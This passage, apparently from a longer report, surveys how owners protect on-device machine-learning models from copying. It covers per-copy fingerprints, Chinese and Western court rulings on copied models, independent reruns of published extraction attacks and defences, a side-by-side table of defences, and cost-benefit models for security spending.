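A mark shared by every copy identifies the owner. If each device's copy has its own mark, the mark also shows which copy leaked. Lederer and colleagues call this fingerprinting, as does *DeepMarks* (2018), an early system that stores a different code in each user's weights. An app with 300 million downloads needs codes of at least 29 bits just to number its copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that recent methods adjust the weights for each user without retraining, so producing the copies need not take much computation.

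Distributing individually marked copies is harder, since an app store normally sends everyone the same package. A vendor could more easily mark each business customer's copy. SenseTime, which has about 700 customers and partners, could then find out whose app a leaked model came from, though not who extracted it.

Tracing also raises the risk of a false accusation. If each of a million devices has its own 20 triggers, and the vendor tests a suspect model against every device's set, about seven innocent devices will meet the seven-in-a-million rule by chance. The vendor needs a much stricter rule, with more triggers or more required matches.

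Someone with two copies can compare them and remove the differences by averaging. A suitable code can still identify the customers involved. Suppose four customers' copies carry the codes 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and a 1 stays readable only if every copy in the mixture has it. If the first two customers average their models, the owner reads 0011, which no other group of customers could produce. This toy code needs one bit per customer. Practical codes are shorter, but *A Secure Fingerprinting Framework for Distributed Image Classification* (2022) describes the existing design of this kind as unsuitable for large numbers of customers.

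Progress on marks that an owner checks by querying the model came later. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) found no earlier scheme of that type that resisted copiers working together. In 2026, *BlackCATT* tested such a scheme for models that several organisations train jointly. Ordinary per-copy marks identified a single leaker about as well as the new scheme did, but failed to identify the culprits when several combined their copies. The new scheme simulates such combinations during training, and it could mostly still identify the culprits even when they built a model by choosing each layer at random from their copies. Heavy pruning could still hide them, but it also damaged the model.

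### Copies that nobody finds

An owner can test a model only if they already suspect it is a copy and can access it. Lederer and colleagues call ownership checks a weak form of protection for that reason. They add that the burden of proof generally falls on the owner, who may need to convince a court that expects more evidence than a matching score.

Selling a stolen model in a public app is risky if the owner searches for it. But the owner cannot query a model that someone runs inside a factory or on a server that only employees can reach. Nor can the owner query a copied face check that a fraudster practises against in private. In these cases, the owner could not detect even a mark that was impossible to remove.

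## What does the law give the owner of a copied model?

An owner who can trace a copy to the original model must still show that the copier broke a law. The Douyin dispute mentioned earlier led to one of the few detailed court rulings on this question. On 15 June 2020, the video app launched an effect that redraws a user's face as a comic character while the camera runs. Seven weeks later, its competitor Yiruike released a similar effect in the camera app B612. Douyin sued for more than ¥5 million, alleging that Yiruike had copied the model's architecture and weights.

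Douyin trained its model on comic characters drawn by artists, paired with data from real people, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). A district court ruled for Douyin, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court dismissed Yiruike's appeal on 31 March 2025.

### How the court compared the models

*科技法治典型案例集* (*Typical Cases in Technology and the Rule of Law*), a casebook from a Beijing party committee's legal office, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Technical experts first compared the pictures that the two effects produced, which matched closely in style, facial detail and flaws. They then compared the models themselves and found close matches in structure, resolution, activation functions (such as ReLU) and the data of the convolutional layers (filters that process an image). The shared flaws are strong evidence of copying, because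 two teams aiming for the same comic style may draw similar eyes but have little reason to make the same mistakes.

Yiruike replied that an outside contractor had developed its effect independently, but it never produced adequate records of the development process, the training data or the tuning. The court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's model directly, because Yiruike could have obtained the model, the two models were nearly identical, and nobody could document a separate origin. Those findings did not include a watermark or an account of how the file left Douyin's app.

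Like a comparison of files, this reasoning could wrongly implicate an honest developer who started from the same public model as the accuser. To prevent this, the Beijing casebook advises courts to treat similarity as lawful when it comes from public technology or legitimate improvement. Developers who adapt a public model should therefore keep their training logs, because a court may ask for them years later.

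### Competition law instead of copyright

Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to compete honestly. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* translates the court's reasoning. Douyin had an interest worth protecting because it had spent heavily on developing the model, and the trained model brought it users and income. Yiruike had skipped the work of drawing training data and training a model, which breached the field's accepted ethics. The copy could also replace the original because the two effects served the same people.

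Copyright did not protect the model. Wu and Zheng (吴 and 郑, 2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* that copyright covers the form in which code or data is expressed, but not the underlying ideas or the content of the data. They add that patents rarely cover a dataset or an algorithm on its own. Article 2 avoids these obstacles because it concerns the copier's conduct, so a court can apply it without deciding whether a model is a "work".

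The general clause is flexible, but it governs businesses that compete, so it fits a rival camera app much better than a fraudster practising against a bank's face check. According to the casebook, competition law is not a remedy for every wrong, and courts should not interpret the general clause too broadly.

The court ordered Yiruike to pay ¥1.5 million in damages and ¥100,000 in costs, together a third of what Douyin had sought. It rejected Douyin's other requests, including one for an order to stop. The damages were worth a little over $200,000, less than Tencent's list price for three years' use of a gesture model. The final ruling came more than four and a half years after the copy went on sale, a long delay relative to the life of a camera effect.

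Other Chinese awards vary enormously. SLW's *Supreme People's Court* reports one in which ByteDance, Douyin's owner, was on the losing side.

| What the defendant copied | Legal ground | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Douyin's comic filter model | Unfair competition | ¥1.5 million plus costs |
| 200 hours of speech recordings for training | Unfair competition | ¥100,000 plus costs |
| Meishe's software kit, used in several ByteDance products | Copyright and trade secrets | ¥82.7 million |
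| Software and design data for industrial compressors | Copyright and trade secrets | ¥166.1 million |

The two large awards rest on copyright and trade secrets, but those cases also involved bigger businesses and longer use, so the legal ground explains only part of the gap.

China's Supreme People's Court put the Douyin case on its list of typical cases in September 2025. Such lists guide lower courts, although Chinese law has no binding precedent of the common-law kind. The case was in the news again in April 2026, but there was no new ruling. Cao (2026), in *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*, reports that the Beijing court presented it among ten notable cases at a news conference on 21 April.

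### Trade secrets

Outside China, trade-secret law seems the most natural way to protect weights. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has much the same test. Protection under either law doesn't depend on who wrote the information or whether it is creative, so a list of several million numbers can qualify as easily as a recipe.

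Trade secret judgments can be large. In August 2026 中国保护知识产权网's *知识产权每周国际快讯* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese commerce ministry site, reported one of $82 million against Ford for taking software trade secrets. An April issue of the same digest noted that American federal courts disagree about what the Act requires an owner to do to identify the secret. That disagreement should matter less to a model's owner than to most, because the owner can point to one exact file.

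Chinese courts have gone furthest in applying trade-secret law to machine learning. In December 2025 the Supreme People's Court decided a case about a product that detects a user's fingertip on a page. The owner claimed its training code and nearly a million labelled images as trade secrets. Its former technical chief had founded a company that supplied an equivalent function in under two months, while the original had taken 17 months. Wu and Zheng explain that this speed, the former chief's access to the claimed secrets and the similarity of the products were enough to shift the burden of proof. The new company then had to show where its model and data came from, and could not.

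Much of that code was open source, but the court treated combining it and training a good model from it as the hard part of the development. An earlier Shenzhen judgment had protected a recommendation system built entirely from public models, because the owner had tested some ten thousand algorithms to find the best combination. Both decisions help the many developers who adapt free models, because a developer who starts from public material can still have a trade secret.

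Secrecy is easy to lose, though. In the case about speech recordings, the owner had explained on its website where to download the 200 hours and how to train on them. The appeal court held that the owner had given up its secret, so it could rely only on competition law. A developer who puts a plaintext model into an app that anyone can download has done something similar. The developer can argue that few users unpack apps, but a court may well find that a file any competent programmer can read is "readily" available.

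### The right to take a product apart

Even when a model is still secret, trade secret law may allow others to obtain it by reverse engineering, meaning working out how something was made by studying it. The American Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from its list of improper means. The EU directive likewise treats information as lawfully acquired when someone gets it by observing, disassembling or testing a product they lawfully possess. A 2020 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court has a similar rule for products bought on the open market.

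Someone who buys a camera and extracts the model from it can rely on these rules. The rules matter for on-device models because the copier receives the model as part of a lawful purchase. But the EU exception covers only people who have no valid duty not to acquire the secret. American law treats theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper ways to obtain a secret, and it also applies to a company that uses a secret while it has reason to know that someone else obtained it that way.

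Trade-secret law therefore works best against insiders and is much harder to use against a stranger who copies the model from a phone. The defendants in the fingertip case were former colleagues with access to the owner's code, and Ford had been dealing with a software supplier.

Cloning a model by querying it is even harder to challenge in law, because the copier only uses the product. A US federal appeals court decision, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), gives owners some hope. A rival had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website. Each quote was public, but the court held that taking them on a scale no person could manage might still be improper. But that rival was drawing on the owner's database through a server, and someone who queries a model on their own phone has a much better claim to be studying a product they own.

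### Whether weights are a copyrighted work

Copyright would be a stronger right than any of these. It binds people who have signed no contract, and buying the phone does not exempt a copier from it. But it is uncertain whether model weights qualify for copyright.

US copyright protects original works of authorship but not processes or methods of operation. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that effort alone does not earn protection, so the expense of training a model is irrelevant. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces automatically, without creative input from a person. A developer chooses the architecture, data and training settings, but the training algorithm sets the individual weights.

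An owner could argue that choosing the training data is creative, as choosing poems for an anthology is. But that choice appears in the dataset, and the weights are produced from it by a long calculation. An owner could also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which the US copyright statute defines as instructions used "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result. That may be right, but a program must also be original to be protected by copyright.

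Two European judgments of November 2025 concerned whether weights contain other people's works, and neither gives a developer copyright in its own weights. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy, because they stored none of the pictures used in training.

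The law protects the code around a model much better than the model itself. People write the software that loads the model, prepares the input and interprets the output, so copyright covers it. A copier who takes a vendor's whole kit infringes that copyright, as ByteDance was found to have done in the Meishe case. A careful copier can avoid this by taking only the weights and writing new code.

### What a contract can reach

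Vendors can forbid extraction in their terms, and American courts have enforced such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a software licence's ban on reverse engineering that copyright law alone might have allowed. Breaking such a promise may also weaken a copier's defence to a trade-secret claim. In the EU the link is fairly direct, since the exception for studying a product covers only people who have no valid duty to limit their acquisition of the secret. The link is less certain in the United States, where the statute refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, which differs slightly from a promise not to take a product apart.

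A contract binds only those who agree to it. A face recognition vendor usually has a contract with the app developer, who has a separate one with the user, so the vendor may have no agreement with the person who extracts the model. Someone who downloads an app package but never opens the app may not have accepted any terms. A competitor that later receives the file has not agreed to any terms either.

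A contract can replace copy protection, as in Neurotechnology's enterprise licence, when the vendor knows who its customers are, can sue them and can expect them to pay a judgment. It offers far less protection against an anonymous fraudster.

### When the copier breaks a lock

Several countries forbid breaking technical locks, separately from any copying that follows. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans circumventing a measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act without proving a loss.

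Section 1201 may not protect models because it covers only "a work protected" by copyright. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a dispute over printer cartridges, a federal appeals court considered a lock on a tiny program that probably lacked the originality copyright requires. The court reasoned that if copyright did not cover the program, the ban on circumvention could not cover it either. By the same logic, if weights are not protected by copyright, decrypting a file that contains only weights does not violate section 1201, however strong the encryption.

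By contrast, nobody had to argue about the first step in a recent American case, because the locked material was videos, which are clearly copyrighted works. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, a California judge let a claim proceed because the YouTubers had plausibly alleged that ByteDance got around some of YouTube's technical protections to collect videos for training.

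A vendor can improve its legal position by encrypting the weights together with the code that runs them, because the copier then has to circumvent encryption on code, which copyright does protect. How much this helps depends on the court. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement, and a copier who wants only the weights could argue that there is none. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010).

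In *Lexmark*, the court also found that a lock did not control access to a second program, because anyone who bought the printer could read that program from its memory. A copier who waits for an app to decrypt its model and then reads the weights from memory might make the same argument. The argument is weaker for an encrypted model, because the printer's maker left its program unencrypted, while the app holds readable weights only as long as it needs them. The statute's definition of circumvention also includes avoiding or bypassing a lock, which is what this copier does.

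The result is similar under European law. The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects locks on works and on some other protected material, such as recordings and databases. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that a user can look up individually. A model's weights fit that category poorly too, because a single weight means nothing by itself.

China may now offer owners the most direct legal route. Rouse's *News & Cases from China* (2026) reports that a revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect in 2025. Article 13 of the law forbids businesses to evade or break technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, where this harms the holder and disrupts competition. The data need not be copyrighted. Courts will have to decide whether model weights count as data, but the wording could cover them.

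### Why breakable encryption helps in court

Encryption has a legal value that engineering tests cannot measure. Trade-secret law requires owners to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets, and a vendor can cite encryption as one even after someone has extracted the model. The vendor can also use it to rebut the claim that the weights were readily available to anyone who downloaded the app.

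The lock need not be strong for this purpose. Section 1201 counts a measure as effective if, in ordinary use, access requires information or a process that the copyright owner has authorised, such as a key. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), a New York court rejected the defendants' argument that the encryption on film DVDs was too weak to qualify. An app that hides its key badly in its own code could therefore still have a lock in the legal sense, if the lock protects a copyrighted work.

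Decrypting a model is also hard to do by accident, so a company's claim that it developed its own model is harder to defend if the owner can show that someone at the company decrypted the original. Obfuscation gives less of this benefit, because a converted or compressed model can look obfuscated even if no one meant to protect it.

A developer with a valuable model has a reason to encrypt it even though a skilled copier will probably succeed, and platform tools such as Apple's make encryption easy. The legal benefit depends on finding the copier and being able to enforce a judgment where the copier is. Encryption doesn't remove the legal exceptions for reverse engineering, so it works better alongside contract terms that forbid extraction.

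### Room for researchers and compatible products

The same rules could stop people from checking whether a model is safe, so legislators have written exceptions. Section 1201 lets someone who lawfully uses a program circumvent a lock to identify the elements needed to make an independently written program work with it. An app developer might use this exception to learn what input format a model expects, but it would not cover copying all the weights into a rival product. In the EU, the Software Directive lets lawful users study how a program behaves and, under conditions, decompile it for interoperability, and it voids contract terms that forbid either. Whether these exceptions apply to a model again depends on whether it is a program. An owner who persuades a European court that weights are software gains copyright but also gives users these rights.

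In the United States, security researchers are protected mainly by an exemption that the Librarian of Congress renews every three years. The current version covers good-faith testing for security flaws on a lawfully acquired device, if the researcher avoids harm to the public and uses the results mainly to improve security or safety. Sun and colleagues extracted models on their own phones and warned the affected companies, which looks like the kind of research the exemption is for. However, the exemption covers only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools made mainly for breaking locks, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban. A team that wants to publish its extraction software has to rely on narrower exceptions in the statute.

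Research on other problems with AI has less protection. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative models. The Register of Copyrights accepted that the research mattered but recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Register reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their online services, including the power to close researchers' accounts, and that an exemption would not remove them.

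That reasoning fits a model on a server but fits one on a phone poorly. Closing an account can't stop a researcher from examining a face-verification model on their own device. The obstacle may instead be an encrypted file, and section 1201 restricts breaking the encryption. A researcher can use the existing exemption to test such a model for security flaws, but has a weaker case for testing whether it fails more often on darker skin, unless that failure also counts as a security flaw. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

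## How do the defences compare when outsiders test them?

Most figures for how well a defence works come from its designers. Outsiders can check them by rerunning the designers' code, or by attacking the defence in a way the designers did not consider. A defence can pass the first check and fail the second. In 2024, Nayan and colleagues ran the broadest set of reruns and counted DarkneTZ and ShadowNet as reproduced, although Zhang and colleagues had broken both the year before.

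### Rerunning the published code

Nayan and colleagues examined 25 attacks and 25 defences. They looked for code in each paper and in a public index, and if the work was recent they also asked the researchers for it. Two graduate students in cybersecurity then had up to a week to reproduce each project's published results. A project counted as a failure if it needed hardware that was no longer available.

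| Kind of work | Examined | Public code | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on app files or memory | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks through side channels and other hardware leaks | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks by queries | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Defences for the model file | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Defences using secure hardware | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Defences against leaks between parts of a device | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Defences against cloning by queries | 5 | 4 | 4 |

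The students reproduced 8 attacks and 16 defences. Industry maintains six of those defences, including Samsung's Knox, and the students reproduced 10 of the other 19. The usual obstacles were missing code, dead links and outdated software, and projects more than five years old gave the most trouble. These failures don't mean that the original results were wrong, but a company that wanted to adopt one of the defences would meet the same obstacles. The students had the least success with side-channel attacks, so a vendor judging the threat from someone with measuring equipment has to rely mostly on results that this team could not rerun.

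The team then tried nine of the projects on models from real Android apps, and only two worked: the search for readable files and ordinary encryption. The software for reading decrypted models from memory recovered nothing complete. A program for cloning models by queries matched its published accuracy of 92% to 94% on its designers' data, but it needed models in the format of PyTorch, a toolkit popular with researchers. The team found eight such models among about 3,000 distinct ones, and none would load. The few academic encryption tools are similarly limited, because they are for TensorFlow and only about 7% of the collected models were pure TensorFlow models.

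ShadowNet, which scrambles the layers it sends outside the TEE, took the most work. A developer has to prepare the model with a specific toolkit, choose a scrambling scheme, split the model by set rules, generate the weights for the protected part, and write one program to run inside the TEE and another to run outside it. The team reproduced the results for the designers' own models, apparently with an emulated TEE, since it lacked the development board that ShadowNet was built for. It could not apply ShadowNet to any model from its own collection, although common Android models should have worked according to the documentation.

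### Time and energy

Encryption adds little delay when a phone loads a small model. Nayan and colleagues found that a Pixel 6 took 0.05 seconds to encrypt a 1 MB model and 0.02 seconds to decrypt it. Only the decryption happens on a customer's phone, because the developer encrypts the file before shipping it. Judging by the scale of their charts, the largest file they tested, at 1,340 MB, took less than 10 seconds on the phone and less than 3 on a desktop computer with an Intel processor. At that speed, a compressed language model of 3.9 GB could add up to half a minute each time an app loads it, unless the app starts calculating before it has decrypted the whole file.

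The team also tested Prediction Poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation, which alter a model's answers to spoil the training of a clone. Each lowered the protected model's accuracy by less than 1%. Prediction Poisoning did more damage to the clones, and Adaptive Misinformation needed less computation. The team ran these tests on the defence designers' own models and datasets because the code failed on models from real apps.

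The energy figures favour encryption by a wide margin:

| Defence | Model | Joules without it | Joules with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | ResNet18 | 0.41 | 3.28 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | LeNet | 0.77 | 29.24 |
| Prediction Poisoning | LeNet | 0.42 | 33.47 |

These measurements came from a tool that reads counters inside Intel processors, so they describe a computer and not a phone. The defences also protected different models. LeNet, an old network for reading digits, is much smaller than ResNet18, so the gap might be wider if all three defences protected the same model.

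Nayan and colleagues don't give the number of answers that each figure covers, which matters more than the difference in models. A phone battery of 15 watt-hours holds 54,000 joules. If a whole session uses 30 joules, the user won't notice. If each answer uses 30 joules, 1,800 answers would empty the battery, and a camera effect running at 30 frames a second would produce that many in a minute. The figures are good enough to show that encryption uses little energy, but a vendor should not use them to estimate how much energy altered answers would use on a phone.

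### What researchers have chosen to study

In their 2026 review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues counted publications and did not rerun the experiments. The introduction mentions 71 works, but the table of selected papers lists 61, with 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. The larger number probably includes the ten earlier surveys they discuss separately.

Four of the 17 attack papers (24%) concern theft of intellectual property, compared with 27 of the 44 defence papers (61%). The abstract gives the second share as half, and the conclusion gives it as two thirds. Six attack papers, but no defence papers, deal with inputs altered to fool a model, so a bank worried about someone fooling its face check has much less research to draw on than a vendor worried about losing licence fees.

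Most of the defences use secure hardware, with 28 of the 44 papers about splitting a model around a TEE or improving the TEE itself. Only five papers, all from 2024 and 2025, are about protecting language models. The search terms did not include watermarking, so the review can't be used to judge how much work exists on it.

A paper's inclusion in the review is not evidence that its defence works. Zhang and colleagues had recovered 95% of the weights that ShadowNet transforms, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues still repeat the designers' claim that the weights "cannot be recovered by an attacker".

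### Why the published figures can't be ranked

The review gives success rates for theft of intellectual property ranging from 33.83% to 99%, but this range can't be used to compare defences because its two ends measure different things. The lower figure is the share of distinct models that developers had left readable in their apps, and the upper figure is how accurately one attack rebuilt 18 compiled models.

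Designers also choose their own measure of theft. The *DynaMO* team reported the share of original weights that an attacker recovered. ArrowCloak's designers reported that their scrambling increased the distance between the directions of private and public weights more than 900-fold, according to Huang, Zheng and colleagues. That distance did not stop Liu and colleagues from building a nearly perfect copy in seconds. A vendor cares about how good the copy is, and Zhou and colleagues, who broke several scrambling schemes in September 2026, define theft that way. The attacker gets a fixed number of scrambled versions of the weights and a fixed number of labelled examples, and wins if

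accuracy of copy ≥ accuracy of original − δ

where δ is the loss of accuracy that still counts as a successful theft. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the copy's accuracy by that of a copy made with the whole model hidden. The two rules can give quite different impressions of the same result. On the ten-category task described earlier, a stolen copy of the TEESlice model was 31.40% accurate, compared with 19.88% when everything was hidden. By Zhang and colleagues' measure the copy is 1.58 times as good as it should be, which sounds like a serious leak. By the other rule the attacker fails badly, because the unprotected model scores 95.91%.

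The results depend just as much on the assumed attacker. NNSplitter keeps 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware and reduces the rest of the model to 10% accuracy. That figure applies to a copier who runs the exposed part unchanged, and doesn't show how well one could do by repairing it with a public model. Nayan and colleagues cite a result in which Adaptive Misinformation cut the clone's accuracy to 14.3%, but the similar defence by Shafran and colleagues, described earlier, barely hindered imitators who had plenty of suitable data.

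Reported slowdowns have the same problem. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that ArrowCloak adds 46% to the running time of a model that is already split between a TEE and a graphics chip. Moving and unscrambling data took nearly all the running time in Zhou and colleagues' slow prototype. Both findings can be true, but a developer who saw only the first would expect a much faster app.

### Tests on equal terms

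A fair comparison needs the same models, data and attacker for every defence. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of splitting a model around a TEE under these conditions, using all 12 combinations of three image models and four datasets. They took the settings for each defence from its designers' paper.

| Design | What it protects in the TEE | Copy's accuracy, relative to whole model in TEE |
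|---|---|---|
| SOTER | A random fifth of the layers | 3.76× |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91× |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03× |
| ShadowNet | Steps between scrambled layers | 4.28× |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28× |

All five defences leave an attacker close to having the whole model. The differences between them are small, and their ranking changes from case to case. When ShadowNet protected AlexNet on one dataset, the attacker's copy was 83.57% accurate, the most accurate copy obtained against any of the five. On another dataset, the copy was 35.98% accurate, the least accurate of the five. A designer who published only the second result could have presented ShadowNet as the best defence.

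Zhou and colleagues likewise used a single attack against four newer designs. Both groups also proposed a defence of their own, so their tests of those defences are not independent, even if their tests of the others are fair.

### The defences side by side

The table uses the attacker profiles from Oesch and colleagues: A1 (queries only), A2 (control of software) and A3 (possession of the device). It also includes MMGuard, which ties a model to one app by making the model's weights usable only with a key derived from the app's signature. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that it protected 37 of 43 apps automatically. Runtime overheads are comparable only within a row. They are the designers' own figures, except those for encryption and altered answers.

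| Defence | Attacker resisted | Left exposed | Running cost | Developer's work | Hardware | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File encryption | A2 and A3, while the file is stored | Weights in memory | 0.02 s to decrypt 1 MB on a phone | Small with platform tools | Ordinary | Reproduced; broken in 18 of the 29 apps that ran |
| *ModelObfuscator* | A2 with automatic tools | Weights in use | 1% more time, 20% more memory | Ship modified software | Ordinary | Broken by its own designers |
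| *DynaMO* | Part of A2 | Rescaled weights | 1% more time, 28% more memory | Ship modified software | Ordinary | None known |
| MMGuard | Part of A2 | Checks inside the app's code | 0.45 s at start-up | Mostly automatic | Ordinary | Reproduced |
| DarkneTZ | A2, for hidden layers | All other layers | Small if one layer is hidden | Choose the layers | TEE | Reproduced; broken |
| ShadowNet | A2 without a public model | Scrambled weights | 1.6 to 3.2 times as long | Five manual steps | TEE | Reproduced; broken |
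| ArrowCloak | A2 without a public model | Scrambled weights | 46% over plain splitting | Adapt model and TEE software | TEE | Broken by two groups |
| TEESlice | A2 | Public weights, answers | 1.4 to 12 times as long | Retrain the model | TEE | None known |
| Amulet | A2 | Scrambled weights, answers | 2.8 to 4.8 times as long | Convert the model | TEE | None known |
| *TZ-LLM* | A2 | Answers, memory chip | 5% to 28% longer to first word | Needs the phone maker | TEE with neural processor | None known |
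| HPNN lock | A2 with the file only | Answers, which reveal the key | Small | Train with the key | Key storage | Broken in 12 of 12 tests |
| Non-transferable training | A2, for forbidden data | The permitted task | Some accuracy | Retrain the model | Ordinary | Broken |
| Altered answers | A1 with little data | Original answer, to A2 | About 30 joules on a computer | Adapt the model's code | TEE to resist A2 | Reproduced; weak against well-supplied imitators |
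| Masked circuits | Some A3 | Answers | 4.7 to 5.4 times area × time | Design a chip | Special chip | None known |
| *THEMIS* watermark | None; identifies copies | The whole model | 0.4 to 8.1 points of accuracy | Left to the app store | Ordinary | None known |

No single defence covers A1, A2 and A3. Every defence with an entry in the last column was at least partly broken, except MMGuard, which outsiders have rerun but not seriously attacked. This record probably makes defences look weaker than they are, because failed attacks are rarely published. For the same reason, "none known" is poor evidence of strength. No break of ArrowCloak was published until August 2026, so the survey that Huang, Zheng and colleagues published in July lists none.

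Oesch and colleagues want researchers to agree on a common benchmark. Each test would report how closely the copy matches the original, the number of queries or measurements used, the attacker's effort and the overhead on the device. The attacker would be free to adapt to the defence. They also want defences tested in combination. Nayan and colleagues show why with an attacker who finds the model file encrypted, turns to memory, finds the model inside a TEE, studies the data passing in and out, and finally resorts to queries. A vendor that blocks all four routes has to pay for four defences. Oesch and colleagues warn that the protection may not add up in the same way, because an attacker who adapts may find one weakness that gets past several of them.

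## When does a defence pay for itself?

Blocking every route to a model can cost more than the model is worth. Whether a particular defence is worth buying depends partly on what a copier would do without it. A rival company gains from copying if

min(L, B, A) > E + W + qD

The left side is the price of the cheapest lawful alternative that is good enough: L for a licence, B for building a model from scratch and A for adapting a free one. The right side breaks down the copier's cost, which was a single amount in the earlier formula. E is the cost of extracting the model, W is the cost of making it work in another product, D is the sum a court would award, and q is the chance of having to pay it.

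For the gesture-recognition app described earlier, the cheapest lawful option was to adapt a free model for about $55,000. Sun and colleagues allowed two hours for each app they tried to extract a model from, which cost about $150 at the engineer's salary they assumed. If W is $10,000 and D is $220,000, roughly what the Chinese courts awarded Douyin, copying costs less on average than adapting the free model unless the chance of losing in court is above about 20%.

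Stronger encryption that turned those two hours into a month of work would add about $12,000 to E and lower the threshold to 15%. Each extra percentage point on the chance of a judgment raises this copier's expected cost by $2,200, about as much as four more days of engineering. Watermarks, contracts and customer records can therefore discourage a rival as much as stronger encryption does. In the 2025 talk *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, the security researcher Asokan similarly considers current methods of preventing or detecting cloning by queries ineffective and recommends "deterrence as defense".

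Deterrence fails against a copier nobody can identify or sue, because q is then zero. The left side of the rule also doesn't fit a fraudster, who can't use a free face model as a substitute.

### What the owner has to gain

A defence pays for its owner if

(p₀ − p₁)H > price of the defence + profit on lost sales

H, the potential loss, is the owner's loss from a successful copy multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. An attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without the defence and p₁ with it. H should include only sales that the owner would otherwise have made.

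Lost sales can easily exceed a defence's other costs. A vendor might have 20 customers who each pay $22,000 a year, Alibaba's list price for its basic gesture model. If a successful copy would cost the vendor $100,000, a defence that cuts the chance of one from 50% to 25% prevents $25,000 of expected loss. But if the defence slows down apps and one customer leaves, the vendor loses $22,000 in fees within a year. That leaves $3,000 to pay for the defence, including the engineers who install and test it.

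Defences against cloning can also reduce sales by making the model perform worse. Shafran and colleagues argue that limiting what its answers reveal means giving up some performance.

### The 37% result

The owner's rule tests one defence at a time, but a vendor that can choose how much to spend also needs to know when to stop spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a model for deciding this, and much later work builds on it. The model applies to any information a company wants to protect, and Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, lists algorithms and intellectual property among the examples.

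Let v be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the owner spends nothing extra, and S(z) the chance after the owner spends z. The expected loss without extra spending is vH, and the net benefit of spending z is

[v − S(z)]H − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the risk, but that each dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The owner should stop spending when another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. For two families of S(z), Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

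The simplest member of the first family is

S(z) = v / (az + 1)

where a measures how effective the spending is. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to its cost gives

z* = (√(vaH) − 1) / a

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured v or a for defences of on-device models. If v = 0.5 and a = 0.0001, the first $10,000 spent halves the risk. With a potential loss of $200,000, vaH is 10 and the best spend is about $21,600. That spend cuts the chance of a successful copy from 50% to 16%, and the expected loss from $100,000 to about $31,600.

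With a potential loss of $20,000, vaH is exactly 1 and the best spend is zero, because the first dollar prevents only a dollar of loss. The best spend is probably also zero for many on-device models, because they have good free substitutes.

| Potential loss | Effectiveness (a) | Best spend | Chance of a successful copy afterwards | Spend as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.0001 | $0 | 50% | 0% |
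| $80,000 | 0.0001 | $10,000 | 25% | 25% |
| $200,000 | 0.0001 | $21,623 | 16% | 22% |
| $2,000,000 | 0.0001 | $90,000 | 5% | 9% |
| $200,000 | 0.00001 | $0 | 50% | 0% |
| $200,000 | 0.001 | $9,000 | 5% | 9% |

For this version of S(z), the best spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. The last two rows show how much the best spend depends on a. When the defence is ten times less effective, the same $200,000 justifies no spending. When it is ten times more effective, the owner should spend less than half as much, because $9,000 already removes most of the risk. A vendor who knows what its model is worth, but not how well a defence works, cannot use this formula to set a budget.

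In the second family, S(z) = v^(az+1), very vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it a modest budget hardly lowers the risk. A face-check model that a skilled fraudster attacks on their own phone may well be above the range. The lender would then do better to spend money on other ways of catching fraud.

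### Where the 37% limit fails

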